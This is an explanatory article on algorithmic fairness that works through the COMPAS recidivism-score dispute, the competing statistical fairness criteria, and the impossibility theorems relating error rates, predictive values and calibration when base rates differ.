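# Why disagreements about fairness in AI persist

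## What is in dispute when people call an algorithm unfair?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that make predictions about people treat those people fairly. A bank may use one to predict who will repay a loan, an employer to predict who will do well in a job, and a court to predict who will commit another crime. The philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers who work on the subject disagree about what fairness requires of these systems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, much of their literature grew out of a controversy that began in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again.

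### The dispute over COMPAS

Northpointe, later renamed equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). In a field guide to the tool, Northpointe (2011) wrote that criminal justice agencies across the United States used it to inform decisions about the placement, supervision and case management of offenders. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive in jail, and the software produces several risk scores, each a whole number from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

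COMPAS does not use race as an input. Accounts of it often say it has 137 inputs, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), the risk assessment uses only six, and most of the other items measure an offender's needs. The code is proprietary. Judges receive the score as advice and may depart from it. COMPAS remained in use after the controversy. LAist reported in 2026 that a California state report names it among six high-risk automated systems used in the state.

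In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The article opened with two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a record of juvenile misdemeanours, scored 8; Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft. The argument rests on the article's statistics, since two cases cannot establish a pattern.

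ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains where those statistics came from. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept those assessed before trial, and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, just under 4 percent were matched incorrectly. The reporters counted anyone arrested again within two years as a recidivist. For the analysis that became famous, they used 7,214 people and treated every medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest.

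COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but its mistakes tended to be false alarms for Black defendants and misses for white defendants. Among defendants who had no new arrest, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did have a new arrest, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had a low score.

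Northpointe answered that ProPublica had neglected the base rate, the share of each group that has the outcome. By ProPublica's counts, 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants were arrested again. The company said that when base rates differ, unequal error rates are "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules". It thought it more useful to ask how often defendants with a given score are arrested again. By that test, COMPAS treated the groups much alike, since 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with a medium or high score were arrested again. ProPublica replied in July 2016 that the point about arrest rates was "true, but not the whole story", and stood by its findings.

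Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, researchers at a university, a criminal justice institute and the administrative office of the federal courts, published a second reply that September, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They took the 5,278 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's main data file and compared new arrests within each risk band. In the low band, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants had a new arrest; in the medium band, 53 and 56 percent; in the high band, 73 and 75 percent. To measure how well the score ranks people, they also calculated the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. It was 0.69 for white and 0.70 for Black defendants, where 0.5 would be guesswork. They concluded that there was no evidence of racial bias in the tool's predictions.

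Very little of this dispute is about data, since each side published the other's best evidence. Flores and colleagues printed a table showing that, among defendants without a new arrest, 42 percent of Black defendants and 22 percent of white defendants were false positives, which is within a few points of what ProPublica found. ProPublica had itself published the 63 and 59 percent figures on which the defence of COMPAS relied.

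They did differ on some technical matters. Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on pretrial defendants, when Northpointe had developed them for people already under supervision after conviction. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica had already said that pretrial decisions were the score's primary use in Broward County. If the objection is sound, it counts against the county's use of the score at least as much as against ProPublica's analysis. The two sides also disagreed about a regression in which ProPublica held age, sex, criminal history and later arrests constant and still found Black defendants 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score. Northpointe called the regression misspecified, and ProPublica replied that it was looking for a link between race and high scores, not trying to predict who would reoffend. Flores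 and colleagues later thought it odd to explain a score by arrests that came after it. Settling these points either way would not resolve the main disagreement.

### One group of 100 people

To see how the same counts can support both verdicts, suppose a tool predicts whether each of 100 defendants will be arrested again within two years. A "positive" prediction here means a prediction of a new arrest, even though that outcome is unwelcome.

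| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool predicts a new arrest** | 45 true positives (TP) | 15 false positives (FP) | 60 |
| **Tool predicts no new arrest** | 5 false negatives (FN) | 35 true negatives (TN) | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Every rate in the COMPAS dispute is a division of one number in such a table by another:

- The base rate is the share of the whole group with a new arrest: (45 + 5) / 100, or 50 percent.
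- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN). Of the 50 people with no new arrest, the tool wrongly flagged 15, which is 30 percent.
- The false negative rate is FN / (FN + TP). Of the 50 people with a new arrest, the tool missed 5, which is 10 percent.
- The share of positive predictions that are correct is TP / (TP + FP). Of the 60 people whom the tool flagged, 45 had a new arrest, which is 75 percent. Statisticians call this the positive predictive value.

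The denominators are easy to mix up. The false positive rate is 30 percent, which is the 15 people in the false positive cell divided by everyone with no new arrest. Dividing the same 15 by everyone the tool flagged gives 25 percent, which is 100 percent minus the positive predictive value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly uses this second denominator for the false positive rate.

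In the Broward County data, the choice of denominator determines which group has the higher error rate. ProPublica counted 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants who had a medium or high score but no new arrest. Among defendants with no new arrest, they are 45 percent of the 1,795 Black defendants and 23 percent of the 1,488 white defendants. Among defendants with a medium or high score, they are 37 percent of the 2,174 Black defendants and 41 percent of the 854 white defendants. Both calculations are correct, but the first gives a rate about twice as high for Black defendants, and the second gives a slightly higher rate for white defendants.

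The two divisions suit people in different positions. A defendant who stays out of trouble can look back and ask how likely people like him were to get a bad score anyway. A judge cannot sort defendants that way, because at the bail hearing nobody knows who will stay out of trouble. The judge has a score and wants to know how likely defendants with that score are to get into trouble. Northpointe, as quoted by ProPublica, made this point when it said ProPublica's error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". That fairly describes the judge's position, but the defendant may still have a complaint. Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar who studied the language of the exchange, lists the choice of classification error first among the argumentative strategies used in it.

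Errors in the data also affect the rates differently, and ProPublica's data contained one. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in building the two-year file left too many recidivists in it, which made the overall rate of new arrests 45.1 percent instead of 36.2. Correcting the mistake changes the predictive values substantially but hardly changes the two error rates. The imaginary group shows why. Removing 20 of the people with a new arrest, 18 whom the tool had flagged and 2 whom it had missed, leaves the false negative rate at 10 percent (3 of 30). The false positive rate also stays at 30 percent, because it involves only people with no new arrest. But the positive predictive value drops from 75 to 64 percent (27 of 42). ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds after the correction, but the predictive values of 63 and 59 percent come from the uncorrected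 file.

### From a score to a decision

COMPAS produces a score from 1 to 10, so counting false positives requires choosing a threshold and treating everyone above it as a predicted recidivist. ProPublica set the threshold between 4 and 5, because Northpointe's own guide said that medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies than low scores". Flores and colleagues objected that the tool was built to convey probabilities across three bands, and that reading it as a forecast of success or failure forces two categories on it. They said that anyone who must split the scores in two should do it both ways, once between low and medium and once between medium and high.

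| Scores that count as a positive prediction | Group | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and above | White | 22% | 50% | 59% |
| 5 and above | Black | 42% | 28% | 65% |
| 8 and above | White | 5% | 80% | 73% |
| 8 and above | Black | 14% | 62% | 75% |

Raising the threshold reduces false positives in both groups but misses more people who go on to reoffend. The choice between these errors depends on how one weighs the harms of detention against those of crime, which the score doesn't measure. Northpointe correctly objected that the lower threshold inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica replied that the disparity was greater at the higher threshold, which is also correct if the disparity is measured as a ratio. The false positive rate for Black defendants is about twice the white rate at the lower threshold and nearly three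 times at the higher one. In percentage points, the gap shrinks from 20 to 9 but doesn't disappear.

A judge's decision comes between the threshold and what happens to a defendant. ProPublica compared scores with later arrests, not with bail decisions, so a false positive in its tables is a person who scored above the threshold but had no new arrest. The tables don't show whether a judge detained that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some scholars still resist judging an algorithm apart from its likely use, since a score affects people mainly through the decisions it informs.

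### Four fairness criteria

A fairness criterion here is a statistical condition that compares how a system's predictions turn out for two or more groups. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, the philosopher Fleisher cites surveys that list eleven, twenty and twenty-one such criteria. Most of the dispute is about four criteria.

Some notation makes them exact. Let G be a person's group, and let a and b be two groups. Let Y = 1 if the person has the outcome and Y = 0 if not. Let Ŷ = 1 if the prediction is positive and Ŷ = 0 if it is negative, and let S be the risk score. P(A | B) is the probability of A given B; in a finished data set, it is the share of the people in B who are also in A.

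#### Demographic parity

Each group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

This criterion addresses the complaint that a system flags, or turns away, one group more than another. It resembles disparate impact in American law, and it ignores whether the predictions come true. In ProPublica's data, 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants had a medium or high score, so COMPAS fails it by a wide margin. The general form for scores, independence, requires the distribution of scores to be the same in each group. COMPAS fails that too, because white defendants' scores were concentrated at the low end while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10. Flores and colleagues denied that such a difference is bias, provided that higher scores go with higher arrest rates.

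#### Equalized odds

The groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = b)

ProPublica's complaint was that people with the same eventual outcome did not face the same risk of a mistake, and that one group faced more of the harmful kind. Equal overall accuracy would not resolve this complaint. COMPAS was right about 64 percent of Black defendants and 67 percent of white defendants, but the groups differed much more in the rate of each type of error. Some critics ask only for equal false positive rates, because a false positive can deprive a person of liberty. The general criterion, called separation, requires that the distribution of scores be the same across groups among people with the same outcome.

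#### Predictive parity

Among people with a positive prediction, the share who have the outcome is the same in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

Predictive parity requires that flagged people go on to have the predicted outcome at the same rate in each group, whereas equalized odds compares predictions among people with the same outcome. It addresses the complaint that a flag is weaker evidence against members of one group, who are still treated like everyone else who is flagged. COMPAS comes fairly close to meeting it. Its flags were right for 63 percent of the Black defendants it flagged and 59 percent of the white defendants, so the small difference does not run against Black defendants.

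ProPublica disputed even this. It cited the likelihood ratio, which divides the share of recidivists whom a tool flags by the share of non-recidivists whom it flags. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. Its own table shows that flagged Black defendants were slightly more likely to be rearrested. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of a new arrest rather than the resulting odds. A flag raised the odds more for white defendants, but Black defendants started from a higher base rate.

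#### Calibration within groups

In each group, the share of people with a given score who have the outcome equals that score. For every score s and every group g:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

If a calibrated tool gives 200 people a score of 0.7, about 140 of them will have the predicted outcome, and the proportion will be the same for the men and the women, or the Black and the white people, with that score. Calibration addresses the worry that the same score means different things for different groups. Fleisher gives the example of a college that scores applicants on their chance of graduating. Suppose 70 percent of the men with a score of 7 graduate, but only 60 percent of the women with that score do. An admissions committee that knew this would have a reason to prefer a man to a woman with the same score.

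The strict version applies only to scores that one can read as probabilities, and a COMPAS score of 7 is not obviously a claim that the risk is 70 percent. Fleisher therefore works with a weaker demand, known as sufficiency, that the shares match across groups whatever their level:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b)

Calibration needs no threshold, unlike equalized odds and predictive parity in the forms above, because one can check it at each score. This is partly why it appeals to people who see COMPAS as a source of information and leave the decision to the judge.

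COMPAS roughly satisfies sufficiency. Within each score band, the rates of new arrests differ by two to six percentage points between Black and white defendants. Flores and colleagues also found that adding race to a statistical model that already included the score, age and sex did not significantly improve its predictions. COMPAS satisfies sufficiency less closely for violent offences, for which 47 percent of Black defendants and 38 percent of white defendants in the high band had a new arrest. ProPublica also found that moving from a low to a high score multiplied the rate of new arrests by 3.61 for white defendants and 2.99 for Black defendants, and concluded that the score performed differently by race. Flores and colleagues replied that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057), even though the sample had more than 10,000 people and trivial differences are usually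 significant in samples that large. Their argument is stronger. However, COMPAS falls far short of equalized odds, which is hard to avoid when a score comes close to sufficiency and base rates differ.

The base rates are rates of arrest, since Y = 1 in the Broward data records a new arrest, not a new crime. Flores and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that the difference between the groups describes "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system". If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a score can satisfy sufficiency for arrest and still overstate the risk that a Black defendant will commit a crime. Demographic parity is the only one of the four criteria that does not use Y.

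## Which fairness criteria cannot be met together, and why?

In this field, an impossibility result is a proof that certain fairness criteria cannot all hold except in special cases. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces such proofs to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers who worked on educational and employment tests found that their definitions of a fair test conflicted. The dispute over COMPAS later prompted new proofs. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that yes-or-no predictions that meet predictive parity cannot, in general, also meet equalized odds when base rates differ. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for risk scores. School algebra is enough to follow both proofs.

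### Predictive parity and equalized odds

Chouldechova's proof uses an equation that links four rates within a single group. To derive it, count the people whom a tool flags, meaning those to whom it gives a positive prediction. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the outcome and (1 − p)N do not. The tool misses a share FNR of the people with the outcome and flags the rest, so the number of true positives is

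TP = (1 − FNR) × pN

It also flags a share FPR of the people without the outcome, so the number of false positives is

FP = FPR × (1 − p)N

The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flags that are correct. If it is 75 percent, there is one false positive for every three true positives. In general,

FP = [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TP

Now replace FP and TP with the expressions above:

FPR × (1 − p)N = [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR) × pN

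Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The identity only rearranges counts, so it holds for both good and bad predictions, as long as no denominator is zero. The imaginary group of 100 defendants had a base rate of 50 percent, a PPV of 75 percent and a false negative rate of 10 percent. The identity gives 1 × 1/3 × 0.9, or 30 percent, which matches the false positive rate in the table of counts.

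The factor p / (1 − p) is the odds of the outcome, meaning the number of people with the outcome for each person without it. The odds are 1 at a base rate of 50 percent and 1/4 at 20 percent. If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate, the other two factors are equal, so the groups' false positive rates must differ in the same proportion as their odds.

The table compares two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. In both groups, 75 percent of the tool's flags are correct, and the tool misses 40 percent of the people with the outcome. The last column shows how group B's results change if its false positive rate has to match group A's while its false negative rate stays the same.

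| | Group A | Group B | Group B with group A's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| True positives | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| False negatives | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 | 640 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% | 43% |

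With equal predictive values, the false positive rate in group A is four times the rate in group B. This can happen even if the tool treats individuals in both groups the same way. At a PPV of 75 percent, there is one false positive for every three true positives. Group B has fewer people with the outcome, so it has fewer true positives and fewer false positives, and those false positives come from a larger pool of 800 people without the outcome. Raising group B's false positive rate to group A's 20 percent would mean flagging 120 more people who do not have the outcome, and only 120 of group B's 280 flags would then be correct.

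The designer of a tool can choose which equality to give up, and Chouldechova works through the options. The table shows two of them, unequal false positive rates and unequal predictive values. A third is to keep both of those equal and let the false negative rates differ, but this can make the tool much less accurate. Group B cannot have a false positive rate of 20 percent and a PPV of 75 percent, because 160 false positives would require 480 true positives and only 200 people in the group have the outcome. Group A's false positive rate would therefore have to fall to 5 percent to match Group B's. That allows 25 false positives and 75 true positives, so the tool would miss 425 of the 500 people in Group A with the outcome, a false negative rate of 85 percent. Chouldechova estimates that the same adjustment to COMPAS would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70 percent.

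She thinks that letting the predictive values differ may be the best choice in at least some cases, and notes that setting a separate threshold for each group can do this. Her reason is that unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment when a flag brings a harsher penalty. Suppose that flagged defendants get twelve months in prison and the others get none. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentence is 2.4 months in group A and 0.6 months in group B. The difference of 1.8 months is the twelve-month penalty multiplied by the gap of 15 percentage points in false positive rates. The same formula applies to people who do reoffend, using the gap in false negative rates. Closing the false positive gap while widening the false negative gap would thus move the disparity from people who don't reoffend to people who do.

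#### When the conflict disappears

If the base rates are equal, the identity does not prevent a tool from meeting both predictive parity and equalized odds. If they differ, a perfect predictor still meets both criteria, and so can some imperfect ones. Matsui Smola and Smola show that, in this case, a tool can meet both only if it produces no false positives or no true positives. Suppose a tool flags 300 people in group A and 120 in group B, is right about all of them, and misses 40 percent of the people it should find in each group. In both groups the PPV is 100 percent, the false positive rate is zero and the false negative rate is 40 percent, so the tool meets both criteria. The case of no true positives, in which every flag is wrong, is of no practical interest. If a tool flags nobody, its PPV is undefined.

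The exception for tools without false positives depends on predictive parity covering only flagged people. A stricter test also requires unflagged people to have the outcome at the same rate in each group. The tool just described fails this test, because 200 of the 700 unflagged people in group A have the outcome (29 percent), compared with 80 of the 880 in group B (9 percent). When base rates differ, a tool can meet both the stricter test and equalized odds only if it sorts everyone correctly, or sorts everyone wrongly and would be perfect with its labels swapped.

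*The impossibility of “fairness”* (Miconi, 2017) also considers the number of people flagged divided by the number with the outcome, which measures how severely a tool treats a group. COMPAS gave medium or high scores to about 114 Black defendants for every 100 who were arrested again, and to about 88 white defendants for every 100. Miconi proves that if base rates differ and a tool is neither perfect nor trivial, at most one of three things can be equal across groups: the pair of error rates, the pair of predictive values, or this ratio. But a tool can still equalize the ratio and one rate from each pair. In the first two columns of the table, the groups have the same PPV, the same false negative rate and the same ratio of 80 flags per 100 people with the outcome. Only the false positive rates and the shares of unflagged people who have the outcome differ.

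### Calibration and equal average scores

Kleinberg and colleagues work with scores between 0 and 1 that one can read as probabilities, so their theorem needs no threshold. It concerns three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in each group.

The two conditions on averages are called balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. They correspond to equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates, respectively. Both are weaker than separation, which applies to the whole distribution of scores and not just its average.

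The first step of the proof is to show that the average of a calibrated score within a group equals the group's base rate. Suppose 100 people in a group have a score of 0.7. Calibration means that 70 of them have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 70. The two totals match at every other score too, so the whole group's scores add up to the number of people with the outcome, which is pN for a group of N people with base rate p. Dividing by N gives an average score of p.

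Now let x be the average score of the people with the outcome and y the average score of the people without it. A share p of the group averages x and a share 1 − p averages y, so

px + (1 − p)y = p

Subtracting px from both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives

y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x)

Suppose that groups a and b have different base rates, p<sub>a</sub> and p<sub>b</sub>, but the same x and the same y. Then

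[p<sub>a</sub> / (1 − p<sub>a</sub>)] × (1 − x) = [p<sub>b</sub> / (1 − p<sub>b</sub>)] × (1 − x)

Because the base rates differ, the odds differ, so the two sides can be equal only if 1 − x is zero. Then x = 1, and the equation for y gives y = 0. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, so these averages are possible only if prediction is perfect, with everyone who has the outcome scoring exactly 1 and everyone else scoring exactly 0.

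The odds have the same role here as in Chouldechova's identity. The average overestimate for people who turn out not to have the outcome is y, and the average underestimate for those who do is 1 − x. In a calibrated score, the overestimate grows relative to the underestimate as the base rate rises.

An example shows the size of the effect. In group A, where the base rate is 50 percent, a tool gives 800 people a score of 0.6 and 200 people a score of 0.1. In group B, where the base rate is 20 percent, it gives 200 people a score of 0.6 and 800 people a score of 0.1. The tool is calibrated in both groups, so 60 percent of the people with the higher score and 10 percent of those with the lower score have the outcome. The average score of people without the outcome is 0.42 in group A and 0.15 in group B. For people with the outcome, it is 0.58 in group A and 0.40 in group B. People in group A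 without the outcome therefore score slightly higher on average than people in group B with it.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a medical test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. A test that estimates each person's probability of being a carrier must have at least one of three defects: its estimates are too high or too low for one sex, non-carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than non-carriers of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other. They stress that this follows from the difference in base rates and has nothing to do with medicine.

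#### The exceptions and the reach of the theorem

The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, for example by giving everyone the base rate as a score, although such a score does not distinguish between individuals. They do not guarantee it, because a calibrated score can still be unbalanced. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups have the outcome. In one group, the tool gives everyone 0.5 because it has no useful information about them. In the other, it gives half the people 0.9 and half 0.1, and both groups' scores are calibrated. People without the outcome average 0.5 in the first group and 0.18 in the second, because the tool is better at telling people apart in the second group.

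Finding an informative score that meets all three conditions can also be computationally hard. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a score exists is NP-complete when people with identical data must get identical scores, even if base rates are equal. No known efficient method solves every case of an NP-complete problem.

When base rates differ, better engineering cannot make the criteria compatible unless it achieves perfect prediction. The proof already assumes that the designer knows the true share of people with the outcome for every combination of recorded characteristics. It also allows scores that use group membership, and even allows people to be assigned scores partly at random. More training data or a better model cannot make prediction perfect if people with the same recorded characteristics go on to have different outcomes.

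The theorem as stated requires strict calibration, but Matsui Smola and Smola extend it to the weaker condition of sufficiency. If 50 percent of the people with a COMPAS score of 7 are arrested again in both groups, one can replace the 7 with 0.5, and replace every other score with its own rearrest rate. The new score is calibrated. If the old score met separation, the new one does too, because the same replacements apply to both groups, and the theorem then shows that the new score must be perfect. This argument requires full separation, because changing the numbers can break an equality that held only between the groups' average scores.

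### Demographic parity against the other criteria

Independence, which is demographic parity applied to scores, conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, because the average of a calibrated score is the base rate. If the base rates in groups A and B are 50 and 20 percent, the average scores are 0.5 and 0.2, so the two groups cannot have the same distribution of scores. Even a perfect tool would violate independence, because it flags exactly the people with the outcome. With 1,000 people in each group, that is 500 in group A and 200 in group B. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency while base rates differ.

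With equalized odds the conflict is less strict. A tool flags a share 1 − FNR of the people with the outcome, known as the true positive rate or TPR, and a share FPR of the people without it. The share of the whole group that it flags is therefore

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

If equalized odds holds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, and the difference between their rates of positive predictions is

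(p<sub>a</sub> − p<sub>b</sub>) × (TPR − FPR)

In the last column of the table, group B has the same TPR (60 percent) and FPR (20 percent) as group A. The tool flags 40 percent of group A and 28 percent of group B. This 12-point gap equals the 30-point difference in base rates multiplied by the 40-point difference between the TPR and the FPR.

For this gap to vanish while base rates differ, the TPR must equal the FPR. The tool then flags people with the outcome as often as people without it, which is no better than random selection. A lottery that flags 30 percent of everyone meets demographic parity and equalized odds, as does a rule that flags nobody. Kleinberg and colleagues note that equal average scores overall conflict with their two balance conditions, but leave out the exception in which x and y are equal, as when everyone gets the same score. Matsui Smola and Smola include it, and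 show that a score which meets both independence and separation carries no information about the outcome.

Demographic parity and predictive parity, as defined for decisions, can both be met even when base rates differ, although people sometimes assume they must conflict. Suppose the tool flags 160 of the 1,000 people in each group and is right about 120 of them. Both groups then have a rate of positive predictions of 16 percent and a PPV of 75 percent, but their miss rates differ. Of the 840 people not flagged in each group, 380 in group A and 80 in group B have the outcome, so the tool misses 76 percent of the people with the outcome in group A and 40 percent in group B.

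Each pair of fairness criteria has different exceptions, so the common summary that no two criteria are compatible is wrong as stated. The table below shows what can still meet each combination when the outcome either happens or does not, and two groups have different base rates, both strictly between 0 and 100 percent.

| Criteria | Applied to | What can still meet them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity and equalized odds | Decisions | Decisions with no false positives, or with no true positives |
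| Calibration within groups and equal average scores among people with the same outcome | Scores | Only a perfect score |
| Sufficiency and separation | Scores | Only a score from which one can read off every outcome |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Decisions | Only decisions unrelated to the outcome |
| Independence and separation | Scores | Only a score unrelated to the outcome |
| Independence and sufficiency | Scores | Nothing |
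| Demographic parity and predictive parity | Decisions | Many informative decisions |

### Scores and thresholded decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem is about scores, and Chouldechova's is about the decisions made by applying a threshold to scores. For two reasons, the theorems together do not imply that a calibrated score must lead to unequal error rates.

A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity, as Chouldechova points out. Suppose people who score above 0.5 are flagged, and the only scores above 0.5 are 0.6 and 0.9. In one group, 100 people have a 0.6 and 100 have a 0.9, so 60 + 90 = 150 of the 200 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 75 percent. In another group, 180 people have a 0.6 and 20 have a 0.9, so 108 + 18 = 126 of the 200 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 63 percent. The flags differ in accuracy even though each score means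 the same thing in both groups, because the flagged people in each group have a different mix of scores. Chouldechova's theorem applies only if the flags have equal predictive values.

The other is that equal error rates at one threshold do not imply equal average scores. A blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, gives an example with two groups of 50 people and base rates of 80 and 20 percent:

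| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome, all flagged | 40 | 10 |
| People without the outcome, flagged | 2 | 8 |
| People without the outcome, not flagged | 8 | 32 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Score of each flagged person | 40/42, or 0.95 | 10/18, or 0.56 |
| Score of each unflagged person | 0 | 0 |

The scores are calibrated in each group, since 40 of the 42 people with a score of 0.95 have the outcome, and so do 10 of the 18 people with a score of 0.56. A single threshold of 0.5 produces the flags in the table, which meet equalized odds. The tool therefore has both calibrated scores and equal error rates, even though the base rates are far apart and it makes mistakes.

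This example is consistent with both theorems. The predictive values of the flags are 95 and 56 percent, so the decisions fail predictive parity, as Chouldechova's identity requires. People with the outcome have an average score of 0.95 in group 1 and 0.56 in group 2, and people without it average 0.19 and 0.11, so the scores are not balanced either. Such cases are also rare. Moving the threshold produces a series of pairs of true and false positive rates for each group, and the two series must share a useful pair. The blog post argues that this is unlikely in practice without making predictions worse for the group in which the tool does better.

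If a score meets separation, then any threshold shared by both groups gives decisions that meet equalized odds, because the same share of people with each outcome lies above it in both groups. Similarly, independence guarantees demographic parity at every shared threshold. A calibrated score therefore cannot have equal error rates at every threshold, but it may have them at the threshold that a court or bank actually uses.

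### What does not follow from the theorems

The results also apply to human judgement. A judge who sorts defendants into likely and unlikely reoffenders produces the same four counts as a computer, so Chouldechova's identity holds for the judge's predictions too. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, written by one of the three people who proved the theorem about scores, attributes the problem to "the very act of predicting risk". Replacing COMPAS with unaided judgement might be wise for other reasons, but it would not make the criteria compatible.

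The theorems also do not excuse every disparity. Chouldechova's identity shows that some disparity must exist between groups with different base rates, but it does not determine its size. With ProPublica's base rates of 51 and 39 percent, a tool with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio for COMPAS was about 1.9, mainly because its false negative rate was much lower for Black defendants, which the identity permits but does not require. Miconi warns against using the incompatibility of the criteria "as a cover for obvious injustices".

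Kleinberg and colleagues assume nothing about how the outcome records were produced, so their theorem holds for biased and accurate records alike. It therefore cannot show how much of a difference in base rates comes from policing. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015, so many people counted as non-recidivists in the Broward County data may have committed crimes that nobody traced to them.

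Most importantly for the dispute over COMPAS, the theorems do not rank the criteria. Their premises are definitions and arithmetic, and none of them concerns what anyone deserves or what a court owes a defendant. Someone who believes that fairness requires both predictive parity and equalized odds can conclude from the theorems that hardly any useful tool is fair to groups with different base rates. Those who find that conclusion absurd can instead deny that fairness requires both, but the theorems give no reason to drop one rather than the other. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they do not mean to recommend how to handle the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

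Northpointe was therefore right that when base rates differ, comparable predictive values lead to unequal error rates. But the same equation also implies that, with those base rates, equal error rates lead to unequal predictive values. Northpointe's choice to treat predictive values as fixed and error rates as a by-product therefore needs a moral argument to defend it.

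## How much room do the impossibility results leave in practice?

The gap in false positive rates that Chouldechova's identity requires can be small. In the earlier example, 75 percent of the tool's flags are correct in each of two groups, and the tool misses 40 percent of the people with the outcome in each group. Each group's false positive rate is therefore 0.2 (1/3 × 0.6) times its odds of the outcome. If the base rates are 50 and 45 percent, the false positive rates are 20 and about 16 percent. The table adds three other pairs of base rates, including the pair in ProPublica's data.

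| Base rates | False positive rates | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | 20.0% and 16.4% | 3.6 points | 1.2 |
| 51% and 39% (Broward County) | 20.8% and 12.8% | 8.0 points | 1.6 |
| 50% and 20% | 20.0% and 5.0% | 15.0 points | 4.0 |
| 10% and 5% | 2.22% and 1.05% | 1.2 points | 2.1 |

Base rates of 10 and 5 percent differ by the same number of percentage points as 50 and 45 percent, but the ratio between their odds is much larger. At 10 and 5 percent, one group's false positive rate is about double the other's, although both are tiny. For rare outcomes, the forced disparity is therefore small when measured as a difference but not as a ratio.

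### Near-fair selections in real data

The theorems concern exact equality, but auditors often accept small differences. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) rounded every rate to a whole percentage and counted the combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values that satisfy the identity linking them to base rates in two groups. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, there were many combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. These are possible sets of rates, not trained models, and the totals depend on the rounding.

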